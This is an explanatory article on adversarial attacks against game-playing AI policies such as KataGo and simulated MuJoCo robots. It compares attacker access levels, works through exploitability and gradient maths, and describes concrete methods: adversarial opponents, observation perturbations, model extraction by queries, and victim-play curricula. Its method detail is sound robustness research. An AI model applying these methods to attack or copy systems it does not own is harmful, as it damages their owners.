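# White-box and black-box attacks on game-playing policies: what access to the victim's weights adds

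## What is a game-playing policy, and what can its attacker see?

A game-playing policy is a function that takes the current state of a game and returns a probability for each action the player could take. In programs that play Go, chess or simulated football well, the function is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are learned in training. Such a policy can beat strong players and still lose to an opponent trained only to beat it. How hard that opponent is to build depends partly on what the attacker can see of the victim, the policy under attack. Some attackers can only play games against the victim, others can run a copy of it on positions they choose, and a few have its weights.

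### How a Go program picks a move

In Go two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A policy network for Go takes the position as input and outputs a probability for each move. Most strong programs pair it with a value estimate, a single number for how well the game is likely to end for the player to move. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, gets both from one network, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write as

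$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position, $\mathbf{p}$ the list of move probabilities, $v$ the expected result (from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win) and $\theta$ the weights.

The network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) numbers these lists by layer, starting with $\mathbf{z}^0$ for the input. The lists between the input and the output are the internal activations, or latents. They contain whatever the network computes about a position on the way to $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$, though nobody designed them to be meaningful to a human reader.

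Reinforcement learning sets the weights. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. The standard goal is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*). In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game. The value of a position is the same expected sum counted from that position onwards, with $\pi$ choosing the moves. A value estimate therefore depends on a particular way of playing, and one that a program learned from its own games can be badly wrong against an opponent who plays very differently.

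During training, the program usually plays against copies of itself, which is called self-play. AlphaZero started from random weights and learned only from its own games.

Before each move the program also looks ahead. David Wu, who wrote the open-source Go program KataGo, describes this in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, as "reading" on top of the network: try the moves that the network suggests, ask the network about the positions that follow, and revise the first impression. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, and it grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's rule for where to look next. At each point in the tree, follow the move $c$ with the highest

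$$V_c + 1.1\,P_c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_c}$$

where $n_c$ counts how often the search has already followed $c$ from this point, $N$ is the same count for all the moves together, $P_c$ is the network's probability for $c$, and $V_c$ is the mean evaluation of the positions examined so far behind $c$. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high probability and few looks so far.

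Suppose the search has made 100 passes through a position. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 passes and an average of 0.55, for a score of about 0.63. Move B has a probability of 0.05, 4 passes and an average of 0.50, for a score of 0.61, so the search follows A again. If B's average were 0.53, the search would follow B instead. A move whose probability is close to zero would rarely be searched with either average. When the search stops, the program chooses a move based on how many passes each one received. The amount of search a program uses is usually measured in visits, the number of positions it examines for each move it plays.

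Search also generates the training data. The network plays better with search than alone, so training pulls $\mathbf{p}$ towards the moves that the search visited most and $v$ towards the result of the finished game. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. KataGo's original main run repeated this loop for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. An attacker's victim is whatever system chooses the moves, which may be the network alone or the network with a search of thousands of visits per move.

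### Two kinds of attack

An adversarial policy is an opponent that makes one particular victim fail using only legal actions in the game they share, such as placing stones or moving a simulated body. An observation attack instead alters what the victim observes, without changing the game itself. For example, the attacker might add faint noise to a video game frame before it reaches the victim's network, so that the victim acts on a slightly false picture.

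According to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), real attackers can often change what a victim observes only by acting in its environment. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that show up in a competitor's market data, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders. That seems right for roads and exchanges, but less so where someone can access the sensor or data link directly. Schott and colleagues also value observation attacks because they simulate faulty sensors, which makes them useful in training even when there is no attacker.

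Some attacks fall between the two. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) discuss an attack by Lan and colleagues that adds two moves to a Go position before KataGo has to reply. KataGo's input includes the recent move history, which now makes it look as if KataGo chose a poor move that the attacker chose for it. Wang and colleagues object that anyone with that much power over an opponent could simply make it resign.

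Researchers don't all use the term "adversarial policy" in the same way. Schott and colleagues use it for any attacker that learns its strategy by interacting with the victim, including one that adds noise to the victim's observations. Most work on games uses it more narrowly, only for opponents inside the game.

### Why a fixed victim leaves a single-player problem

Learning a two-player game is hard partly because the other player keeps learning too. An attacker usually avoids this difficulty because developers train the victim and then deploy it with fixed weights. Gleave and colleagues note that validating a model and then freezing it is standard practice in safety-critical systems.

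The consequence is easiest to see in symbols. Let $s$ be the state of the game, $a_\alpha$ the adversary's action, $a_\nu$ the victim's action, and $T$ the rules, which give the probability of each next state $s'$. The victim draws its action from its policy $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$. Since that policy never changes, it can go into the rules once and for all:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

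The victim is now part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker faces a Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of single-agent reinforcement learning, and can use any standard algorithm. In Go, the attacker places a stone, the victim's reply is treated as the environment's response, and the attacker then moves from the new position. A perfect solution would be the best possible response to this victim. The victim's exploitability is how much better the attacker would do with that response than if both sides played perfectly.

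The reduction holds only if the victim's settings, including its number of search visits, stay the same and its action depends on the state alone. Several of the simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked carry a memory from one step to the next. Strictly speaking, their state includes that memory, which an attacker who only plays against them cannot see.

An attacker can work out $T$ in the formula from the public rules of Go, but needs access to the victim to know $\pi_\nu$. Gleave and colleagues allow their attacker only sampled actions, so they have it learn by trial and error. An attacker who can evaluate $\pi_\nu$ at will can compute every term of the sum, and can therefore plan ahead instead of waiting to see what the victim does.

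### From no contact to full weights

With the least access, the attacker has no contact with the victim before the real game, and so can't compute anything about it. They know the rules, and perhaps roughly what sort of program the victim is. They can develop an attack against another program and hope that it transfers, which Wang and colleagues call an extreme case of a black-box attack. An outsider preparing to play a company's unreleased engine in a one-off match is in this position.

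With play-only access, the attacker sees only the victim's moves, which are samples from its policy, and the results of the games. That is enough for reinforcement learning, but learning the probabilities behind the moves is slow. After $n$ encounters with the same position, the estimate of a move's probability $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a move with a probability of 50%, the standard error is still five percentage points after 100 encounters, and Go games seldom return to the same position after the opening. The typical case is a hosted opponent on a Go server. Its owner can also cap the number of games. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, consider such a limit normal for systems that developers offer through an interface they control.

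With query access, the attacker can feed the network any input, including positions that no sensible game would reach, and read the exact probability of each move without first steering a game there. They can then look ahead using these probabilities instead of guessing how the victim would reply. If the victim uses search, the attacker also has to run that search at every simulated reply to find the victim's move, which multiplies the computation by the victim's search budget, according to Wang and colleagues. Anyone who downloads an engine and runs it without looking at its internals has query access.

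The queries may also return the value estimate. The attacker can then compare predicted results with real ones and investigate positions that the network scored as sure wins but the victim went on to lose. In a zero-sum game, the victim's value estimate with its sign reversed is also a first guess at the attacker's own prospects, as Casper and colleagues point out. This guess is rough because the victim learned the estimate against other opponents. Some victims have no value estimate to read, because many training methods need one only during training and a developer can leave it out of the finished agent.

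A downloaded copy of KataGo gives both the policy and value outputs for any position. Hosted opponents sometimes show them too. AutoGo, a Go program played on the web, has a teacher mode that shows the policy network's raw probabilities for the top moves, the value network's estimate after each of them, and the win probabilities after search. The overlay covers only the current game, so an attacker can't query arbitrary positions, but still learns much more than from the moves alone.

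An attacker with a live view of internal activations receives, at every step, the state of the game and a list of numbers from inside the victim's network. In the football experiment of Casper and colleagues, these numbers came from the final layer, which the network uses to compute both its action and its value estimate. The attacker can feed the numbers as extra input to their own network, which learns during training how to use them. The live view alone doesn't show how the numbers would have changed in a different position. Outsiders rarely get this view, but developers testing their own agent can have it whenever they want, which Casper and colleagues count as an advantage for the defending side.

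An attacker who holds the full weights can do all of this on their own hardware, with no limit on queries and nobody watching. They can also compute gradients, the exact rates at which any output changes with any part of the input. According to Schott and colleagues, the simplest gradient attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The attacker can also use a copy of the weights as the starting point for an opponent, or study the network's internals. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, for example, offers network files and, for at least one of them, the raw checkpoint from the training software. The project added a new and very strong large network to its downloads in April 2026.

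An attack can therefore use less access than is available. Anyone can download KataGo's weights, but Wang and colleagues limited their attack to querying the model. They started their adversary from random weights because copying KataGo's would have broken that restriction.

### Black, white and gray

An attack is white-box if it uses the victim's weights or internal activations, and black-box if it uses neither. A black-box attacker may have play-only or query access, and the type of access makes a large difference to what they can compute. Published work defines these categories differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also defines them differently. It covers machine learning in general and classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows.

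| What the attacker has | Label | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled actions from play | black-box | Gleave and colleagues |
| Network outputs for any input, no weights | gray-box | Wang and colleagues |
| Answers to queries, no other knowledge | black-box | NIST |
| Action probabilities and value estimate at each step of play | white-box | Casper and colleagues |
| Internal activations at each step of play | white-box | Casper and colleagues |
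| Architecture, parameters and training data | white-box | Schott and colleagues |

Casper and colleagues' use of "white-box" is the easiest to misread. One of their "white-box" adversaries sees the victim's action probabilities and value estimate, which are outputs, but no activations. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which they call gray-box, could query the same outputs in any position. Neither adversary is white-box by the definition above.

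NIST uses "gray-box" for everything between full knowledge and almost none, and one of its examples is an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Wang and colleagues built their adversary on KataGo's published design, so their attack can reasonably be called gray-box, even though query access alone would count as black-box. NIST is less consistent about white-box attacks. Its general definition also requires knowledge of the training data and training settings, and it gives an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as another example of gray-box. Its section on white-box evasion attacks (those that alter a finished model's inputs) requires only the architecture and parameters. An attacker who has only a downloaded network file could therefore count as either white-box or gray-box.

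NIST's distinction between two kinds of black-box attack is more relevant to games. In score-based attacks the model returns its confidence in each answer, while in decision-based attacks it returns only the answer. Reading KataGo's move probabilities is score-based access. Seeing the move it plays only loosely resembles decision-based access, because a decision-based attacker chooses the inputs, while an opponent on a Go server has to reach every position by playing.

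## Why would weights help an attacker who can already query the policy?

An attacker who can run the victim's network on any position can already see how it would respond. Having the weights can reduce the work needed to find a way to beat it. The saving is enormous for some attacks, but for others there is little theoretical reason to expect any.

### The best attack depends only on the victim's behaviour

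Suppose the attacker plays a policy $\pi_\alpha$ against the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$, and let $u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$ be the attacker's average result. A best response maximises it:

$$b(\pi_\nu) = \arg\max_{\pi_\alpha} u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$$

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, let $u^*$ be the attacker's average result when both sides play perfectly. The victim's exploitability is then

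$$u\big(b(\pi_\nu), \pi_\nu\big) - u^*$$

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the same measure, averaged over the two seats a player can take.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Always playing paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, for an average of 0.25. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response. Perfect play on both sides averages 0, so the program's exploitability is 0.25. The calculation uses only the three probabilities, so it is the same whether the program is a lookup table or a network with a billion weights.

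Longer games work the same way. The probability of any complete game is the product of the attacker's move probabilities, the victim's move probabilities and the probabilities of any chance events in the rules, and $u$ is the average result over all such games. The victim affects $u$ only through $\pi_\nu$, and different weights can produce the same $\pi_\nu$. For example, many networks use units called ReLUs, which add up their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling everything that goes into such a unit and halving the weights on its output doesn't change the network's output, so the attacker's best response stays the same.

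For a small game, a computer can find the exact best response to the victim's policy by working through every possible game. Timbers and colleagues report that this takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a toy version of poker. Go is far too large for this method, so an attacker has to train an opponent and hope that it comes close to the best response. Wang and colleagues note that such an opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

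The true figure may be much higher. Timbers and colleagues also trained opponents against their own chess program, built on AlphaZero's design. These opponents could exploit a version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues believe the opponents facing the later versions never won a game to learn from. If so, the later versions may have weaknesses this method couldn't find.

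Exploitability measures how well the best response does against a policy, not how hard that response is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, because the best response always beats both. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training it takes to learn the exploit. Access to the weights could greatly reduce that training, but it doesn't change the policy's exploitability.

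### When a look inside the victim does allow a better attack

The exceptions all involve information that the attacker isn't supposed to have. Suppose a poker program holds an ace or a queen with equal probability. It always raises with the ace, and raises a third of the time with the queen. An attacker who knows this policy and sees a raise can work out that the program has the ace with probability 3/4. A best response can't use any more information about the card than that. The search that Timbers and colleagues designed stays within this limit because it samples the opponent's cards from the probabilities that the opponent's play implies, and never uses the real cards.

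An attacker who can see the program's internal activations during play may be able to read its card from them, since the card is part of the network's input. Seeing the move probabilities before the program moves would reveal the card just as well here, because a 100% chance of raising means an ace and a 33% chance means a queen. With either view, the attacker can win more than the best response would.

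A victim's memory can hide information in the same way if it depends on something the attacker didn't see. If the attacker saw everything the memory depends on, they can reconstruct it by feeding the same observations to a copy of the victim.

None of this applies when both sides see the same thing and the victim has no hidden memory. In the football experiment of Casper and colleagues, both networks received the same picture of the pitch, and everything the attacker read from inside the victim was a function of that picture. An attacker without that access could therefore, in principle, have learned to play in exactly the same way. This is true even of the attackers who saw the victim's action probabilities before moving, because a fixed victim always produces the same probabilities from the same picture. They did not see the action the victim drew from those probabilities, which would have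 been a real advantage.

None of these exceptions applies to an attacker who has only the weights. A downloaded network file doesn't contain the cards that a program on someone else's server is holding. To see those cards, the attacker needs a live view of the victim during the game.

### Learning to win without a derivative of the victim

Attackers usually find an approximate best response by starting with a bad opponent and improving it, often with policy gradient methods. In the policy gradient derivation, the fixed victim is part of the attacker's environment, so the transition probabilities $T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha)$ already include its replies.

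Let $\phi$ be the weights of the attacker's own network, $a_t$ the attacker's action at step $t$, $\tau$ a complete game and $G(\tau)$ its result for the attacker. If $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting position, the probability of the whole game is

$$p_\phi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T_\alpha(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The attacker wants to raise the average result $J(\phi) = \sum_\tau p_\phi(\tau)\, G(\tau)$, and so needs to know how $J$ changes with each weight in $\phi$. Since $\nabla_\phi\, p_\phi = p_\phi \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi$, the answer is an average over games of $G(\tau)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for $\rho_0$ and $T_\alpha$ don't contain $\phi$, so their derivatives are zero. That leaves

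$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_\tau \Big[ G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

The attacker plays a game, works out which change to $\phi$ would make each of their own moves more probable, and makes those changes in proportion to how well the game went. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, derives the formula for any environment and points out that $G$ enters as a plain number, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate it. Here the environment includes the victim, whose moves affect which games occur and how they end. No derivative of the victim's outputs appears in the update, so an attacker who knows those derivatives can't use them there. The AlphaZero-style training that Wang and colleagues used differs in detail, but it also needs only the victim's outputs.

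The method's weakness is noise, because a win makes every one of the attacker's moves in that game more probable, including the bad ones, and these errors take many games to average out. Subtracting a baseline from $G$, such as the expected result from the current position, can reduce the noise a lot. Even a poor baseline leaves the average update unchanged, as long as it depends only on the position. An obvious candidate is the victim's value estimate with its sign reversed, which the attacker can get with query access alone if the network outputs one.

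The attack of Casper and colleagues fits the same method. If $m(s)$ is the list of the victim's activations in state $s$, the attacker's policy becomes $\pi_\phi(a \mid s, m(s))$ and the same derivation applies. The attacker needs access to the victim's activations, but not to its gradients.

### Sending a gradient through the game

There is another way to improve the attacker. If a small change in the attacker's action causes a small change in the next state, which causes a small change in the victim's reply, calculus can follow the whole chain. Write the rules as $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, b_t)$, where the victim's action is $b_t = \mu(s_t)$. If the attacker's next action stays the same, the effect of $a_t$ two steps later is

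$$\frac{d s_{t+2}}{d a_t} = \left( \frac{\partial g}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial b}\, \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial s} \right) \frac{\partial g}{\partial a}$$

The weights supply $\partial \mu / \partial s$, the gradient of the victim's policy with respect to the state. Every other factor comes from the rules of the game. One of these, $\partial g / \partial a$, multiplies everything else, so the attacker can use the victim's gradient to adjust its own action only if the rules are differentiable.

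The rules of Go have no derivative, because a player chooses one of 361 points or passes and can't move a stone by a fraction of a point. In the football game, each player similarly picks from 19 separate actions. *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (2017) states that using the chain rule requires the outcome to be a differentiable function of the parameters, whereas the $\log \pi$ formula also works for separate choices.

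In Go, an attacker could use gradients as a hint about which empty point most influences the victim's reply, but this treats adding a whole stone as a tiny change. With query access, the attacker can try a stone on every legal point and run the network on each resulting position, which gives the exact effect of each stone in at most 361 queries.

Simulated robots are more promising, because their actions can be forces of any size. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several simulators that provide the derivatives, including Brax and MuJoCo's MJX. With one of these and the victim's weights, an attacker could compute the whole chain of derivatives, though the result might not be much use. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a simple case. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if a setting $\theta$ plus random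 noise is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Raising $\theta$ raises the average score. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the slope at $\theta = 0$ is about 0.4. But the derivative of each individual attempt is zero, because a small enough change in $\theta$ doesn't change the score. Averaging these derivatives over a million attempts still gives zero, with no variation between them to suggest an error.

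Collisions and other contact produce such jumps, and Suh and colleagues find that steep but smooth approximations of a jump cause similar problems. The $\log \pi$ formula remains correct on average in both cases. Games between simulated robots tend to involve a lot of contact, so having the weights may not help much even there.

Tree search also breaks the chain of gradients, whatever the rules of the game. Visit counts are whole numbers, and the search switches from one move to another only when their scores cross. In the earlier example, where move A scored 0.63 and move B 0.61, raising B's score by 0.01 changes nothing, but raising it by 0.03 makes the search switch to B. Most small changes therefore leave the final move the same, and a few change it abruptly. The weights still give exact gradients for the network at every position in the tree, but these describe the network's outputs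 before the search, not the move the program finally plays. To predict that move, the attacker has to run the search or approximate it, which query access already allows.

### What a gradient is worth in queries

Gradients are much more useful to an attacker who can alter the victim's input directly, because the attacker no longer has to produce the change through legal moves in the game. A toy victim shows how much gradients help. It has two actions and picks action 1 with probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is a list of $d$ input numbers, $w$ and $b$ are the weights, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The attacker can shift each input by up to $\varepsilon$ and wants to make action 1 as unlikely as possible.

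An attacker who has the weights can compute the best shift, $-\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$, without any queries. This shift moves each input as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the sum. The sum drops by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which can be large even if each input moves only slightly. The football observation in Casper and colleagues' experiment consists of 72 × 96 × 16 = 110,592 numbers. If $\varepsilon$ and the size of every weight are both 0.01, the best shift lowers the sum by about 11, which reduces the probability of action 1 from 99% to less than 0.2%. Shifts of the same size in random directions would typically change the sum by only about 0.03.

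An attacker without the weights can recover them if the victim returns exact probabilities. Since $\log \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$, each query gives a linear equation in $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ suitable queries are enough to solve for them. For an input the size of the football observation, that means 110,593 queries. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on models they had trained on commercial services. They copied an Amazon-hosted digit-recognition model in 70 seconds, using 650 queries, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. At that rate, 110,593 queries would take a little over three hours.

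An attacker who can choose the inputs but sees only which action the victim picks needs many more queries. When an action's probability is near 0.5, $n$ samples at each of two inputs give the difference between its probabilities with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. To detect a difference of 0.01 at two standard errors, the attacker needs about 20,000 samples at each input. Repeating this for every number in a football-sized observation would take about 2.2 billion samples. A smarter attacker would need far fewer by making larger changes or changing many numbers at once. When Tramèr and colleagues hid the probabilities and used only the predicted labels, their attacks on neural networks and multiclass linear models needed up to 100 times as many queries.

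The toy victim is easy to copy because its $w$ is the same for every input. In a deep network, the gradient differs from one input to the next. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) describes how flat boundaries divide the input space of a ReLU network with one hidden layer into cells. The network is linear within each cell, so its gradient there is constant and corresponds to $w$, but the gradient changes across a boundary. An attacker who has measured the gradient for one frame of a game has to measure it again for the next. At 110,593 queries per frame, a thousand frames would take about 110 million queries. With the weights, each frame takes one forward and one backward pass. The sign rule loses its guarantee, though, because a shift of $\varepsilon$ may cross into other cells where a different direction would be better.

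The attacker could instead try to recover the whole network once. For a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ units, Milli and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of $h \log h$ queries if the victim returns gradients, but at least on the order of $dh$ if it returns only outputs. With 100 hidden units and the football game's input size, $dh$ is about 11 million. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) proves that output queries can also recover three-layer networks exactly, with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the network. The proof assumes, among other things, that the first layer has fewer units than there are inputs. KataGo's 60-block networks are far deeper than the networks these proofs cover.

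All of these numbers measure what it takes to copy a gradient or a network, and an attack may not need to copy either. For example, in *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a genetic algorithm to search for a few pixels to change in Atari frames, given only the victim's action probabilities.

### Four things that weights can supply

Weights could therefore help an attacker in four ways, each of which is a hypothesis to test against the evidence:

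- Gradients should help most when the attacker can alter observations. They might help in games with smooth simulated physics, and should do little in Go. An attacker with a local copy that only answers queries can approximate them by changing one input at a time, which becomes expensive when there are many inputs.
- Internal activations might speed up the attacker's learning by providing useful features of the position that the attacker's own network would otherwise have to discover. Ordinary queries don't return them, but the outputs may already contain much of what the attacker needs.
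- A copy of the weights could be the starting point for the attacker's own network. A Go network with random weights loses almost every game at first, so Wang and colleagues had theirs begin against weak early versions of KataGo. But they also argue that random weights encourage exploration, where a copy of the victim might simply become a stronger Go player. A head start could therefore help or hurt. Query access doesn't provide one, although the attacker could train a network to imitate the victim's answers.
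- Unlimited local copies allow the attacker to play millions of games and to run the victim inside their own search. Anyone with query access to a local copy already has this. It is new only to an attacker who previously faced a hosted victim with a limit on games or queries.

Unlimited copies make it easy to misread a comparison between white-box and black-box attacks. Someone who obtains the weights of a hosted program gets all four things at once, and may do better only because they can play as many games as they like. To measure what gradients or activations add, an experiment has to allow the black-box attacker as many games and queries as the white-box attacker.

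## How far does an attacker get without the weights?

Gleave and colleagues beat simulated robots just by playing against them, and Wang and colleagues beat KataGo with an attack that only queried its network. Against some victims, both attacks won so often that access to the weights could hardly have raised the win rate. Access might still have reduced the compute the attacks needed, or helped in the games where they did badly.

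### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained for two-player contests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo, two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" fight, and the last one standing wins. Every robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints, so the opponent's body is part of the victim's input.

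The victims had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. Bansal and colleagues had published the weights, but the attack used them only to run the victims.

The attacker's network started from random weights and learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy gradient method. It received a positive reward after a win, a negative reward after a loss or a draw, and no reward during play. Training took 20 million timesteps, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

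Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the number the victims trained for. This figure slightly understates the training the attack took, because Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim and reported the results of the best one. Together, the five trained for 100 million timesteps, or 7% to 15% of the victim's total. The researchers also tried 100 random training configurations on two of the games before settling on one, but the attack still takes little compute.

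In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, while the ordinary blocker won 47% against the same runner. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the floor, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse these victims, using one that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so strangeness alone wasn't enough in those games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50% of games, which makes the adversary's success there less impressive.

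To find out how the adversarial blocker was winning, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner. They always gave the runner's network the same typical starting position for the blocker's joints. This made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But the blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker.

So the adversary wins through what the runner observes. This resembles an observation attack, except that the adversary produces the misleading input with its own body. An attacker with the weights might find misleading poses by using gradients to compute which joint positions change the runner's output most, then training the adversary to reach them. Gleave and colleagues didn't try this, and in You Shall Not Pass it could have added at most 14 percentage points to the adversary's win rate.

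The attack left more room for improvement in Sumo. A humanoid that falls over in Sumo loses immediately, so the adversary couldn't lie on the floor and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

The adversary did badly against the ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because an ant's joints add only 15 numbers to the victim's observation, compared with 24 for a humanoid, so the adversary has less of the observation to manipulate. That may be right, but four-legged robots also differ from humanoids in other ways, such as being harder to knock over.

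### Better play-only attacks, and some that need a little more

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve the attack by changing the reward. A bare win or loss gives the attacker little guidance, so they had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write more detailed reward functions. In each round it wrote four candidates, and an attacker trained briefly on each one. GPT-4o then used the training statistics to pick the best candidate and based the next four on it. For humanoid Sumo, the final reward included points for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent.

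After four rounds of this, the attacker trained fully on the winning reward. It then trained further with an extra reward for disturbing the victim at critical moments, when a bad action harms the victim most.

| Game | Win-or-loss reward | GPT-4o's reward | With critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Sumo | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 87% | 91% |

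The first column is Jiang and colleagues' own run of Gleave and colleagues' method, and its results are suspiciously low. In You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues reported 86% for the best of their five adversaries, so the improved attack does about as well as the original did. Averaging over several runs might explain why the rerun scored lower. Still, most of the gain in the table came from a better reward, which requires no extra access to the victim. If a comparison gave a white-box attacker a good reward and a black-box attacker a poor one, the effect of the reward would look like a benefit of having the weights.

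The full method also needs a bit more than play-only access. The attacker sees the victim's observations as well as its own. To find the critical moments, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the victim's actions with random ones and measured how much worse it did. An attacker can do that with a copy of the victim in their own simulator, but not when playing against a hosted opponent.

An attacker may not need to be the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders, such as other cars on a road, that take no part in the victim's task. Because the bystanders can't observe the victim's reward, they learned from visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victim and delays to its task. They also observe only part of the scene, so a second network estimated the reward from what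 they had observed so far.

Peng and colleagues report that this attack reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, by 80% in a highway driving simulation and by 40% at a simulated intersection. They also compared the reward estimate with a conventional reward on three StarCraft II maps and in both driving simulations. The estimate lowered win rates more in four of these five tests and by the same amount in the fifth. On one of the maps, which had two bystanders, training took 2 million episodes with the estimate and 18 million with the conventional reward. The owner of a hosted system would probably notice someone playing either number of episodes.

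### Training against a copy of KataGo

A few bad movements make a humanoid fall over and lose. A strong Go program can usually still win after a few poor moves, so an attacker has to induce mistakes serious enough to lose the game. Wang and colleagues did this with a method they call victim-play. Their adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from positions on its own turns. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

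The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of the time. Evaluating a position with the smaller network takes about one forty-eighth as much computation.

The attacker's network started from random weights, so it had almost no wins to learn from at first. But Wang and colleagues used KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict things like which player will own each point of the board. The network can learn to do this as well from losses as from wins.

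The adversary also began with easier opponents. In the first attack, it played six KataGo networks from weakest to strongest, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It moved to the next network once it was winning more than half its games. None of the six used search.

The second attack had 28 stages. The adversary first played a very early KataGo network the same size as its own, then worked up to the strongest network, all without search. KataGo's search then grew from 2 visits per move to 131,072, roughly doubling at each stage. In these stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

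This curriculum relied on practice against weaker versions of KataGo, which were available because its developers publish networks from throughout its training. An attacker with only the final weights would have to weaken the network somehow, perhaps by mixing in random moves. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether that would work.

### Searching with the victim's replies

The adversary also searches before each move. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. Here that prediction would be wrong, so Wang and colleagues changed the search. Their sampling version, A-MCTS-S, picks the next move $c$ in the tree as follows:

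$$c = \begin{cases} \arg\max_c \; V_c + k\,P_c\,\dfrac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_c} & \text{if the adversary is to move} \\[2mm] \text{a random draw from } \pi_\nu & \text{if the victim is to move} \end{cases}$$

The first line is KataGo's search rule, with $k$ as the exploration constant. $V_c$ and $P_c$ come from the adversary's network. The averages and counts leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended. In the second line, the search queries the victim's policy network and draws a move from its probabilities.

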